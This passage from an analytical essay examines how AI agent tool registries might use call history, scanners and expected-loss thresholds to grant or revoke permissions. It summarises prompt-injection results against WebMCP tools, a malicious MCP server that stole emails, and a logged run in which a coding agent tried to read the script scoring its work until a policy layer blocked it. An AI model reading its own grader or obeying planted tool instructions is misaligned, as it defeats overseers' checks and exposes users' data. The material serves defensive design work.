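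*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) follows this reasoning in a design for WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Its browser layer compares what each tool declares with what it does. If a tool declared as read-only contacts a server, its label drops immediately to red, the lowest of three tiers, without any averaging.

This rule has its own drawbacks. Lee and colleagues' monitor reacts after the tool has acted, so the first theft succeeds, and it may attribute a change on the page to the wrong tool. If invoice-export sends a copy to the supplier because someone left a diagnostic feature on, the log looks the same as it would for a theft. A person should investigate before the tool is trusted again or permanently distrusted.

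### Evidence from outside the record

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that haven't happened yet, argues for putting all available information into the prior, or starting estimate. The usual "uninformative" priors can give different results. After 1,000 harmless calls, the uniform prior gives a mean harm rate of 0.1 percent, while the Jeffreys prior gives 0.05 percent. For invoice-export, the available information could include its publisher's identity, a code review and security scan results.

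Knowing who published a tool protects a company against impostors and gives it someone to hold responsible, but it is weaker evidence of the publisher's intentions. Techzine reports that the developer of the malicious postmark-mcp used his real name and had a mature GitHub profile. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* describes him as an independent software engineer from Paris. He deleted the package from npm after it was found to be malicious, according to The Hacker News.

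Lee and colleagues found that verifying a tool's origin did little to stop harmful content. When they planted malicious instructions in tool descriptions, 69 of 80 attacks succeeded without any defense, and 71 of 80 succeeded when the browser added labels based on each tool's origin and behavior. When the instructions were hidden in a tool's results, the labels only reduced successful attacks from 42 to 38. In these tests, the attacker's script ran on the same site as the legitimate tools, so its tools got the same valid credentials.

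Code review can reveal harmful behavior that a tool hasn't yet shown. If a review flags 90 percent of malicious tools and 10 percent of harmless ones, a clean result is nine times as likely for a harmless tool as for a malicious one. In Kaur's calculations, it would take about 4,400 harmless trials to get equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.05 percent over one of 0.1 percent. The review's detection rates here are illustrative, and a clean result from a reviewer who misses most backdoors is much weaker evidence.

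Automated review is still far from reliable enough for anyone to assume such rates. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* studied about 19,000 MCP servers. An AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in the source code, and a second agent with the same model kept just over 15,000 of them. An agent with a different model then reviewed a random 2,287 of those and upheld only 438, or 19 percent. The second model could also be wrong, so the figure measures disagreement more than accuracy.

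### How reliable the scanners are

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of security scanners for MCP servers. Many published servers don't start without repairs, so the researchers used a group of AI agents to build, diagnose and fix them. Their collection, MCPZoo, has 64,611 unique servers, of which more than 37,288 can run for testing. Existing scanners flagged 96.89 percent of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample the researchers checked by hand were correct. Different scanners' results also often conflicted.

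An alert that nearly every server receives carries little information. Even if the scanners flagged every risky server, an alert could raise the estimated chance that a server is risky only by a factor of about 1.03 (1/0.9689). Some alerts may still be worth reading, but the overall label "risky" doesn't help the company compare invoice-export with anything else.

Scanners also miss real attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports a test with 120 purpose-built malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan detected four of the servers, all with manipulated tool descriptions. A clean result from that scanner would therefore have done little to distinguish these malicious servers from harmless ones.

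Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, defends scanning but wants more modest labels. His scanner gives 63 percent of servers its lowest risk grade, in sharp contrast to the 96.89 percent in Chen and colleagues' study. He separates signals backed by a verifiable record from third-party claims and from guesses based on patterns. Verifiable records are scarce. Of the 74,101 servers indexed by 6 September 2026, only 2,122 carried a build attestation, a signed statement of how the package was built. Most of the 45,525 safety findings came from a generic code check, and 24,373 were matches for a single pattern of the lowest severity.

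Schipper also points out that dashboards often use the same green for "we found nothing" and "we never looked". His scanner gave 1,944 servers a good grade without reading their code, so it marks them as having insufficient evidence. A registry that imports scan results needs to make the same distinction. It should also store the server version scanned and the scan date, because the servers in his index together average 3,657 releases a day.

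Two scanners can disagree about a server and both be right, so his claim that at most one can be right is too strong. AppSec Santa (2026) notes that three open-source scanners inspect different things: patterns in tool descriptions, changes in configuration, and the supply chain and authentication. One scanner can correctly find nothing in a description while another correctly finds a weak password setup. AppSec Santa ran two of the scanners on 33 servers with 433 tools and judged 6 of 27 detections to be genuine concerns. It calls the other 78 percent a false positive rate, but this is the share of alerts that were wrong, and the share of harmless tools that received an alert was much lower.

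The best answer to the poor results is that scanners can check suspected flaws by running the server. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a program that traces how outside input could reach a dangerous operation in the code, then tries to send input along that path. It reports a flaw only if the attacker's value reaches the operation. In a comparison on 260 servers, it raised no false alarms on servers without known flaws but missed some flaws in the vulnerable ones. The program looks for accidental weaknesses that an outsider could exploit, so it might not report a backdoor the supplier added on purpose.

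The scanner described in *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) is closer to what the company needs. It runs servers in a sandbox and checks the outgoing data it observes against each server's declared abilities. It ran 26 of 28 dedicated MCP servers but only 35 of 91 repositories overall, mostly because the rest were hard to start automatically. Such a scan could reveal an undeclared upload by invoice-export before the tool handles a real invoice, but only if the tool makes the upload during the scan.

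## Using a tool's history in permission decisions

The company's policy requires an employee to approve every call to invoice-export, and its registry lists 1,000 calls to version 1.4 with no recorded harm. A permission system can use this history only to rank tools, leaving authorization to the policy. It can also use the history to tighten permissions but never to loosen them. Or it can use the history to loosen them too, for example by waiving the employee's approval.

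### Three designs

If history only ranks tools, the agent prefers invoice-export to a less reliable exporter, but an employee still approves each call, so the design saves the employee no time. *Diviner* uses its counts of successes and failures this way. The main argument for the design is that it limits the damage from a wrong or falsified record, which can make the agent choose a worse tool but can't give any tool a permission that the policy withholds. Ranking still matters for security when the policy allows several tools, because the agent sends its data to the one it ranks first.

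If history may only tighten permissions, the policy sets the most lenient possible ruling. With deny stricter than ask, and ask stricter than allow, the rule is:

final ruling = the stricter of the policy's ruling and the history's ruling

An attacker who falsifies a good record for a tool then gains nothing beyond what the policy already permits, but one who makes a useful tool fail repeatedly could still get it blocked.

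The main reason to relax permissions for tools with a good history is that people stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, argue that operators eventually switch off a control that interrupts them over every consequential action. Their employer sells a control designed to avoid this, but the concern is reasonable. However, when permissions depend on history, a mistaken or manipulated record can remove a check that would have prevented harm.

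The table shows how each design would handle invoice-export under the company's policy.

| Situation | History only ranks | History may tighten | History may also loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, ordinary export | Ask, but prefer this tool | Ask | Allow |
| Version 1.4, after an upload to an unknown host | Ask, but prefer another tool | Deny | Deny |
| Version 1.5, no recorded calls | Ask | Ask | Ask |

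Whether history tightens or loosens a policy depends partly on how the company writes the policy. Suppose the policy allows ordinary exports, but a history rule requires approval until a version has 600 calls without harm. Formally, history only tightens this policy, but in practice a long enough record ends the approvals, just as a waiver would. The advantage of writing the rule this way is that a person has decided in advance which exports could ever run without review.

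### Agentao's decision procedure

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that runs agents on a user's own machine and rules on every proposed tool call. The possible rulings are ALLOW, PROMPT, which asks a person, and DENY. The software works through these steps and stops at the first one that produces a ruling:

1. **Hard denials.** It denies calls that fail a fixed safety check.
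2. **Read-only mode.** If this mode is on, it denies any tool not marked as read-only.
3. **Run restrictions.** It denies calls that match a deny rule for the current run.
4. **Host rules.** It applies the first matching rule set by the user or the host application, which can give any of the three rulings.
5. **Mode rules.** It applies the first matching rule for the active permission mode. One mode, for example, allows controlled file edits but prompts for broad network actions.
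6. **Tool default.** It prompts if the tool is marked as requiring confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

The order in which the software checks rules determines which ones can override others. A host rule that allows a call can't override a run restriction, because the software checks run restrictions first. The host rule does override the tool's own confirmation requirement, because the software never checks that requirement once the host rule has allowed the call.

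Each rule can test the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the running system. Jin and colleagues don't include execution history in that state, but a developer could add it, and the effect would depend on which step used it. A run restriction could deny invoice-export after it contacts an unlisted host. A hook, a small program that runs before the tool, could turn ALLOW into PROMPT when the failure rate rises. Both only tighten permissions, but a host rule could loosen them by allowing version 1.4 to send one month's invoices to the archive if the registry shows at least 600 calls without harm. Such a rule would skip the confirmation requirement, but the hard denials, read-only mode and run restrictions would still apply.

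In Agentao's example of a conditional permission, an agent that handles customer-support tickets may send a reply only if the confidence value in the call's arguments is at least 0.9. This is a weaker signal than the tool's history, because the model proposes those arguments and a manipulated model could write 0.95. A count that the registry computes from the host's records would be harder for the model to influence.

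In another example from Jin and colleagues, the agent runs on a schedule with nobody present to answer a prompt, so the host has to decide beforehand what the agent may do. If the company scheduled its exports for the middle of the night, an "ask" decision would mean waiting until morning. These examples illustrate the design, but Jin and colleagues did not measure how accurately it enforces permissions or how much it slows the agent.

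### Layers that can only narrow permissions

Several systems add a layer that can restrict what the existing policy allows but never extend it. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such a layer for coding agents that repeatedly improve a program. Before each tool call, the layer checks who is calling and what the call would do against a set of rules. A single denial blocks the call, and if no rule applies, the host's normal permission check decides. In one logged run, an agent tried to read the script that scores its work, and the layer blocked the call. The agent's instructions also prohibited this, but the block didn't depend on the agent following them.

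*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies the same principle when one agent delegates work to another. The agents can use only the tools that everyone in the delegation chain is allowed to use, and if any agent needs a person's approval for an action, that requirement stays in force. Without this rule, the accounting agent could avoid the company's approval step by passing the export to a reporting agent with a looser policy.

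*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that narrows an agent's permissions to fit each request. The system issues a short-lived certificate listing the kinds of action and the data that the user's request justifies. If the user asks for a summary of recent records, the system hides the export tool, even though the agent's credentials would permit an export. Zhu and Wang prove that the system accepts a call only if the standing policy also allows it.

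That proof doesn't show that the certificate is narrow enough. If software misreads a request for a summary as a request to export, the agent keeps the export tool. In 306 end-to-end trials, no unsafe call ran to completion, but the system accepted unsafe actions as drafts at rates of 9 to 27 percent. A history-based layer would have the same weakness. It could never grant more than the policy allows, but it might fail to tighten permissions when it should.

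These layers respond to roles and requests, whereas Lee and colleagues' browser design uses a tool's past behavior. A tool with a verified origin gets a green label and may run directly if it acts as declared. If it declares that it changes its local environment, its label is yellow and each use requires a light check. Observed violations turn the label red, but good behavior can't turn yellow into green, so a tool's record can only tighten its permissions. Wang and colleagues describe Agent-Sentry, which limits calls according to learned behavior, the user's intent and the source of each argument. Such a system might stop an invoice-export call whose destination came from an email instead of the employee's request.

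### A minimum trust score for tools

Some designs make access depend on a trust score. *Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) proposes such a design for a company's tool registry. Tool squatting means registering a tool under false pretenses, for example as a copy of a trusted one. The paper's zero-trust approach treats no agent or tool as trustworthy by default, and administrators must register every agent and tool.

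An access policy names a tool, the agents that may use it, and conditions such as a daily limit and a minimum trust score. In one example, a text summarizer has a trust score of 92 on a scale from 0 to 100. When an agent requests access, the system checks the agent's identity and the policy's conditions, including whether the tool's current score meets the minimum. If every check passes, the system issues a credential that works only for that tool and expires soon.

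The score depends on:

- how current the tool's version is, and any upgrades
- known vulnerabilities in the software it depends on, and their severity
- how reliably the vendor has released patches
- signs that attackers are exploiting the tool

The system logs usage for security analysis, but the score as described doesn't use execution history, such as success rates or past effects. Narajala and colleagues left the score's formula and weights to future work, along with tests against simulated attacks.

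This kind of score can favor a different version than an execution history would. Version 1.5 of invoice-export is newer than version 1.4 and has an updated date library, so it would probably score higher, even though the company has never run version 1.5. Both kinds of evidence are useful, since a record of successful exports doesn't reveal a newly discovered vulnerability, and a version with a current library can still drop eleven invoices. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorization in agents, also bases its tool rating on origin and gives high values to locally hosted functions, signed programs and authenticated services from the original provider.

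### Thresholds for each capability

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, use past behavior to grant and revoke permissions, but they score agents, not tools. Their system rates each agent on five layers: whether its claims are reliable, whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it keeps to its role, and how it fares on social and institutional accountability. Each rating comes from discounted counts of passed and failed checks, with extra weight on failures. If failures count three times as much as successes, an agent that passes 90 percent of its checks settles at

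0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75

A low rating on one layer lowers the ratings of layers that depend on it. If an agent has a cooperation rating of 0.8 but a reliability rating of 0.3, and cooperation depends fully on reliability, its effective cooperation rating is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The system then combines the effective ratings into an overall score that stays close to the lowest of them, so an agent can't compensate for unreliable claims by being cooperative.

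Each capability, such as a tool call or permission to write, has its own threshold for the overall score and can also have thresholds for particular layers. The agent holds the capability only while it meets all of them, and the system checks this at every step.

The researchers tested this in a simulation of one agent, run with 400 random seeds. For the first 80 steps, the agent was about 90 percent reliable on every layer. The reliability of its claims then dropped to 30 percent while its cooperation stayed at 93 percent. With the threshold at 0.55, the system revoked the high-risk capability after a mean of 3.1 steps (median 2). A system based only on cooperation would never have revoked it.

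The speed of the response probably depends on how close the agent already was to the threshold. Under the paper's update rule, three steps at the lower reliability reduce the expected rating for that layer only from about 0.75 to 0.68, so the overall score must have been only slightly above 0.55 before the change to fall below it so quickly. An honest agent in the same position could lose the capability after a few chance failures, and Nipu and colleagues do not report how often such mistaken revocations occur.

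The simulation also assumes that each layer has a check that usually detects problems. A tool registry could adapt the method by rating a tool's code integrity, network destinations and output separately. An unexpected destination would then lower invoice-export's overall score even if every file were correct. But if nobody monitored destinations, the overall score would be no better than the success rate.

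### The expected-loss test

A company can choose thresholds by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it might prevent. If a call does harm with probability p, the harm costs L, and a review costs c, waiving the review makes sense only if

p × L < c

Suppose it takes an employee a dollar's worth of time to review an export. The 1,000 calls without recorded harm put a 95 percent upper limit of 0.3 percent on p, provided that the company would have noticed any harm. The result then depends on what the export contains and where it goes:

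| Export | Possible loss | Expected loss per call | Waive the 1-dollar review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month's invoices to the archive | $200 | $0.60 | Yes |
| All invoices ever issued, to an outside address | $50,000 | $150 | No |

At this limit, the break-even loss is about 333 dollars. Substituting 3/n for p shows how many harmless calls the company would need:

n > 3L / c

The ordinary export needs more than 600 calls. The large one needs more than 150,000, which would take over 150 years at 1,000 exports a year. Using the mean harm rate from a uniform prior, 0.1 percent, instead of the upper limit doesn't change either decision, since the expected loss becomes 20 cents for the ordinary export and 50 dollars for the large one.

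The test assumes that a review would catch every harmful call. If employees catch only half of them, waiving the review of the large export costs up to 75 dollars, still far too much. If employees approve everything without reading it, the review prevents almost no harm, and by the formula it should be dropped even for the large export. The company should then fix the review or block the export, because the export is still dangerous.

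A risk that is acceptable for one call can also add up over many. Over 1,000 ordinary exports, the company would save 1,000 dollars in reviews and expect to lose at most 600 dollars, for example in three incidents of 200 dollars each. Taneja and Weber calculate that at a failure rate of 0.5 percent, there is a 99.3 percent chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions. A company that can tolerate only one failure a year should therefore base its limit on that yearly figure. The calculation also doesn't cover a tool that behaves well until someone trusts it.

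Both exports in the table use the same tool with the same record, but only one passes. A single trust level for invoice-export would either require pointless reviews of ordinary exports or let the dangerous one through. Trust therefore has to be specific to an action and its arguments.

*KAIJU* (2026) describes a permission check in which a tool can report a different impact for different arguments, so reading a file and overwriting it can be treated differently. Whoever triggers the run, such as a scheduler or a human operator, sets a separate level of authority that the model can't change. However, the tool's author declares the impact, and a supplier has a reason to understate it if that means fewer reviews. The company should therefore make its own estimate for tools it didn't write.

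### A ledger for each resource and action

Taneja and Weber's system keeps a separate record for each pair of a resource and an action class, so an agent might be allowed to write documentation in a code repository but still need approval to change business logic there. The system uses fixed rules, rather than a language model, to sort each command into one of 33 action classes. If several classes fit, it uses the most severe.

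At first, each action of a given class on a given resource waits for a person to review it. An approval adds one to a counter for that pair of class and resource, and a rejection resets it to zero. Once the counter reaches a threshold, the pair "graduates", and its later actions can run unattended. Thirteen classes never graduate, including access to credentials, destructive commands and running code fetched from the internet.

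The product's default threshold is ten approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber criticize that number themselves, because ten clean results can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. They propose choosing a tolerable failure rate for each class and calculating the required number of clean results with the equation behind the rule of three.

| Example of action | Tolerated failure rate | Clean approvals in a row | Expected total approvals |
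|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Running ordinary shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Changing business logic | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| Deleting data or deploying software | None | Never graduates | None suffices |

The last column assumes that the true failure rate equals the tolerated one. A more reliable agent would graduate much sooner. With a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, it would need about 69 approvals on average to get 59 in a row without a failure.

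The reset rule also provides less protection than the 95 percent suggests. The required number limits the chance that an unreliable agent passes one fixed series of trials, but the agent can try again after every rejection. An agent that fails 5 percent of the time will eventually get 59 approvals in a row, after an average of 392 trials. One that fails 10 percent of the time would need about 5,000. The company could prevent this by also setting a maximum failure rate over the whole record. Another problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that the ledger measures failures under human review, but the agent then works without it.

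Taneja and Weber tested the system on public skills, which are folders of instructions that tell an agent how to do a task. They picked skills that security scanners had cleared but whose instructions included an action that never graduates. The agent attempted such an action with 23 of 53 skills, and the system stopped all 23. Of the system's 170 decisions, 145 concerned ordinary shell commands, and letting those run unattended would have reduced interruptions from 3.2 to 0.5 per skill. Because every decision in the test was a hold or a block, the experiment shows how much reviewing graduation could save, but not whether the graduated actions would be safe.

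The company could use a similar ledger for invoice-export, with one record for ordinary exports to the archive and others for different destinations. The key would have to include the tool and its version as well as the resource and action class. Otherwise, a waiver based on version 1.4's history could also apply to version 1.5.

### New tools, expiry and revocation

A new tool has no history, so a system that loosens permissions has to start by asking a person to review each call. Under the expected-loss test, a tool needs about 3L/c harmless calls to earn a waiver. Each review costs c, so the reviews cost 3L in total, or three times the possible loss. For the ordinary export, that is 600 dollars and about seven months of reviews. If the supplier releases a version every month and each version starts with no history, no version will earn a waiver this way.

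The company can reduce this cost by limiting what early calls can do. If version 1.5 may write only to a test folder, where a mistake costs at most 20 dollars, 60 harmless calls are enough to justify waiving review for that folder, but not for the real archive.

Missy applies extra checks to tools that score below a threshold, but a tool with no history starts well above it and so doesn't get them. Whoever sets such a threshold should check which side of it new tools start on.

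A waiver should also expire. Zhu and Wang's certificates are a useful model because they have an end time, the operator can revoke them earlier, and the full design ties them to the user, the session and the versions of the policy and tool registry. The company's waiver could last six months and cover version 1.4 with a particular code hash, one month's invoices and the archive as destination. A call that doesn't match the waiver would go to an employee.

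The thresholds for granting and revoking a waiver should differ. Suppose the company counts only the past year's calls and grants or revokes the waiver at an expected loss of exactly one dollar, which corresponds to 600 calls. If the count varies between 590 and 610, the company will keep granting and revoking the waiver. Nipu and colleagues' system uses the same test for granting and keeping a capability, so it could have this problem.

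The company could instead grant the waiver when the expected loss is below 75 cents and revoke it when the loss exceeds $1. With 1,000 calls in the past year, invoice-export qualifies at 60 cents. If use falls to 700 calls, the expected loss rises to 86 cents and the waiver stays in place. At 500 calls, it reaches $1.20 and the tool needs approval again. The gap between the two thresholds is meant for gradual changes in the evidence. After a confirmed harmful call, the company should revoke the waiver at once and let only a person restore it.

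### Irreversible actions

Some systems never allow an irreversible action just because a tool has a good record. Taneja and Weber argue that no number of successes makes an unrecoverable action recoverable. Similarly, in Zhu and Wang's design, a high-risk action never runs immediately, however high the system's confidence about what the user wants.

The expected-loss test is more permissive than a rule requiring approval for every irreversible action. It treats an irreversible action as one with a large loss, so it would allow the action after enough harmless calls. It also allows irreversible actions with a small loss, such as deleting temporary files that software can recreate. The argument for the stricter rule is that people can badly underestimate a loss they have never experienced. If the true loss from publishing the customer list is ten times the company's estimate, the calculated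 expected loss will be too low by the same factor.

Sometimes the company can make the action reversible instead. An agent can prepare a payment as a draft, or the bank can hold it for a day so that someone can cancel it. The company could then apply the expected-loss test to preparing the draft and still require a person to approve releasing the money.

### What the approver needs to know

When a call does require approval, the history can help the employee decide. *AgentTrust* (2026) defines an evaluator that takes the history and a proposed action and returns a ruling, a risk level, a confidence value and a plain-language explanation. A prompt that shows only "trust score: 97.9" would encourage the employee to approve, even though the score doesn't assess the current call. A more useful prompt would read, "Version 1.4 has sent 1,000 exports to the archive. This export goes to an outside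 address for the first time."

A language model can write such explanations, but it shouldn't influence the decision. In Taneja and Weber's product, fixed rules decide first and a small model then describes what the agent changed, so text planted to persuade the model can't affect permission. The planted text could still mislead the employee who reads the description, so ordinary code should fill in the most important facts, such as the destination, the number of invoices and whether the tool has done this before.

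## How trust in a tool can reinforce itself

Suppose the company grants the waiver, so version 1.4 of invoice-export can send one month's invoices to the archive without an employee's approval. A year later, the registry lists 2,000 calls without recorded harm instead of 1,000, and someone proposes waiving approval for other destinations too. Employees reviewed only the first 1,000 calls, but the registry doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

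Trust in a tool reinforces itself when it changes which evidence the company collects, and that change raises trust further. A rising score alone doesn't show this, because the score would also rise, justifiably, if employees kept checking every export and finding nothing wrong.

Suppose a company gives two identical copies of a tool different starting trust scores, one high and one low. If it collects the same evidence about both, the scores will converge. But if the higher score brings more calls or fewer checks, the scores can stay apart even though the copies behave identically.

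### Choosing the tool with the better record

Suppose the company has two currency converters, A and B, that each succeed in 90 percent of calls. A's first call succeeds and B's fails. The Beta estimate is then 67 percent for A and 33 percent for B, so an agent that always picks the converter with the higher estimate calls A from then on.

| Stage | Calls to A | Estimate for A | Calls to B | Estimate for B |
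|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one call each | 1 | 66.7% | 1 | 33.3% |
| After 100 more calls | 101 | 89.3% | 1 | 33.3% |
| After 1,000 more calls | 1,001 | 89.9% | 1 | 33.3% |

B gets another call only if A's estimate falls below 33 percent, which would take about four failures in a row at the start. This has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever happening. The first two calls have an 18 percent chance of separating the tools this way, so the situation is not rare.

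Since the two tools are equally good, the company loses little. But if B's true success rate were 98 percent, the same start would still happen 1.8 percent of the time, and the agent would then have eight avoidable failures in every 100 calls.

Researchers study such choices as multi-armed bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's result. Trying an option to learn about it is called exploration, which a greedy method never does on purpose. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives the same example with raw averages, where the lockout is permanent because B's average of zero can never exceed A's. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that the greedy method would not have this problem if every option's result were revealed each time. The lockout therefore comes from the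 missing evidence about B, not from preferring the tool with the better record.

Having many users doesn't solve this problem for a shared registry. If each agent uses the shared history to pick the tool that looks best for its own task, the agents together act like one greedy method, according to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026). The paper cites proofs that such failures remain fairly likely even when every option starts with many samples. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise on how a greedy method can abandon the better of two options after a fixed trial phase.

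Greedy choice still works well in many settings. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that greedy choice does well with many options and relatively few rounds, because at least one good option will probably perform well in its first trials. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) finds that it succeeds more often with more initial samples, less noise and larger differences between options. A company choosing among 30 search tools may therefore need little deliberate exploration, while a company with two payment tools of similar quality is at greater risk from misleading early results.

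A ranking formula can strengthen the effect. Cruvero's *Tool Registry Restructure*, the documentation of an agent platform, describes a search that scores each tool as

0.5 × similarity + 0.35 × quality + 0.15 × recency

Similarity measures how well the tool's description fits the request, and recency decreases with the time since the tool's last successful call. A tool that agents stop calling loses its recency points even if it hasn't changed. The full recency bonus equals 0.3 points of similarity, so an idle tool's description must fit the request much better than a busy tool's for the two to rank equally. But the search returns up to 20 tools by default, so the idle tool may still appear and the model may pick it.

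### Tools that never get a second chance

Distrust can also preserve itself. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender, which learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. If the lender rejects someone who would have repaid, it never finds out. Likewise, if the registry blocks a tool that would have worked, it records no executions that could show this.

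Cruvero's design quarantines a tool if its quality score stays below 0.3 for five calls in a row, and the search then leaves it out. If the cause was an expired password that someone has since renewed, only a new call can show that the tool works again. A circuit breaker handles this better because it allows a test call after a delay.

AgentCap gives agents trust scores and counts denied requests as anomalies, which could push a low score even lower. If denials caused by the low score also count, an agent that keeps requesting an action it is no longer allowed to take will lose more trust with every request, although it has done nothing new.

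Selection therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates. If A looks better than it is, the agent calls it often and its estimate soon falls to the true rate, but if B looks worse than it is, the agent never calls it and the estimate stays wrong. A tool that only needs approval for each call can still build up a record, since every approved call adds to it.

### Less review, less recorded harm

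Suppose a tool does harm in 2 percent of its calls, and the company finds out only when an employee reviews the finished call and its log. If an employee reviews all of 1,000 calls, the record will show about 20 harmful ones. If the employee reviews a random 10 percent, it will show about two. The table gives the expected numbers.

| Share of calls reviewed | Harmful calls | Found in review | Recorded harm rate | Rate divided by review share |
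|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.02% | 2% |

The tool hasn't changed, but its recorded harm rate has fallen tenfold. A policy that treats the drop as an improvement will cut reviews again, and the recorded rate will fall to 0.02 percent. Unlike the selection loop, this loop preserves mistakes in the tool's favor, because a harmful tool that looks safe gets fewer reviews and so continues to look safe.

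Dividing the recorded rate by the share of calls reviewed restores the 2 percent. But the corrected estimate is much less certain, because two harmful calls in 100 reviews are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent. There is also a 13 percent chance that 100 reviews find no harm, in which case the corrected estimate is zero too.

The correction also requires that every call have a known chance of review. Suppose nine of 900 ordinary exports and 11 of 100 large exports do harm. If employees review 5 percent of the ordinary exports and half of the large ones, they will find about six harmful calls in 95 reviews. Dividing that count by the overall review share would give a harm rate of 6.3 percent. The company can avoid this overestimate by weighting each harmful call by the inverse of its own chance of review, so one found in a large export counts as two and one found in an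 ordinary export counts as 20. The estimate is then 2 percent, which is the true rate.

Weighting can't correct the estimate if some calls have no chance of review. Weighting also fails if reviewers choose calls for reasons the log doesn't contain, such as a warning from a colleague, because the company then can't work out how likely each call was to be reviewed. If reviewers catch only half of the harm in the calls they review, the corrected rate will be 1 percent instead of 2.

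### Missing outcomes in bail, lending and policing

Researchers call this problem selective labels, where earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime. Courts use software to predict these outcomes, but its developers can observe them only for people whom judges released.

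*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for correcting the gap exactly. Among cases with the same recorded features, the decision to observe the outcome must be unrelated to what the outcome would be, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. A judge who acts on something seen in the courtroom that isn't in the file breaks the first condition, as does an employee who picks exports to review by instinct.

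*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between strict and lenient decision-makers, who often get similar cases more or less at random. If the company assigns exports at random to two employees, and one reviews half of them while the other reviews a tenth, the first employee's findings give some idea of what the second misses.

A model that learns only from the cases it accepts can become badly wrong about the cases it rejects. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example where 90 percent of people belong to one group, 10 percent belong to another, and everyone has a good outcome. The model accepts only the smaller group and retrains on the results. Its single parameter then moves to the end of the permitted range where it predicts the worst outcomes for the larger group, which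 it never observes. The researchers restricted the model to get this extreme result, but the result doesn't depend on anyone reacting to the model's decisions.

Their remedy is to assume the worst about unobserved outcomes, within limits the decision-maker can justify. The bound on the resulting error grows with the share of unobserved cases and the width of those limits. In a lending simulation, this method performed nearly as well as a model trained on every outcome.

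The company can apply the same idea to its 1,000 calls, of which it reviewed 100 and found two harmful. If it knows nothing about the other 900, the harm rate across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.2 to 90.2 percent. If it can use sandbox logs to rule out a harm rate above 5 percent among those 900, the range narrows to 0.2 to 4.7 percent.

The best-known analysis of how such a gap can grow comes from research on predictive policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with one officer and two areas. It represents recorded incidents as balls in an urn, with one color for each area, and each day a random draw decides where the officer goes. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn.

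When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on chance and the starting counts, so it doesn't show that the areas are alike. When the rates are 10 and 11 percent, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. The same would happen if a company assigned reviewers to tools in proportion to the harm already found in each. If two tools had harm rates of 10 and 11 percent, the second would eventually get all the reviews, and the first would have a clean recent record because no one was reviewing it.

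Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using past incidents and estimates of drug use. A fair split would have sent 56.7 percent of patrols to the first area, but the model sent all of them there. Giving older incidents less weight didn't prevent this. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it. By the paper's equation, the first area would then get about 60 percent of patrols. Complaints from suppliers would similarly reduce the company's error, since they arrive whether or not anyone reviews the export.

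Weighting discoveries by the inverse of the patrol rate did work. If 90 percent of patrols go to one area, the system discards 90 percent of the incidents that officers discover there. The simulated split then settled near the correct one, though it remained noisy when the researchers applied the method to PredPol, a commercial prediction program. The method assumes that officers discover crimes in proportion to how many there are. The simulations show how the loop works but don't measure how large it is in any real police force.

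### Grades, approvals and copied scores

Trust in a tool can also reinforce itself when the model that runs the agent rates the tool's output, because the rating isn't an independent check. In Cruvero's design, a language model rates the relevance and correctness of each tool's output after the call, and the registry multiplies the average rating by the success rate to get the tool's quality score. If the same model runs the agent and doesn't notice during the task that an export lacks eleven invoices, it may miss the error again for the same reason and give the export full marks. The high quality score then makes the agent more likely to choose the tool again.

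*Diviner* avoids this by relying on causes that engineers have confirmed. Its shared procedures change only after a replay on old cases and approval from the people responsible for them. It also cites research in which models that corrected themselves without new outside evidence became less accurate. The drawback is that engineers must establish what happened, and some incidents never get a definite answer.

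Human approval has the same weakness if the approver sees the score first. An employee who approves an export because the screen shows "trusted" adds an approval to the record, and the registry may count that approval as new evidence that the tool is trustworthy.

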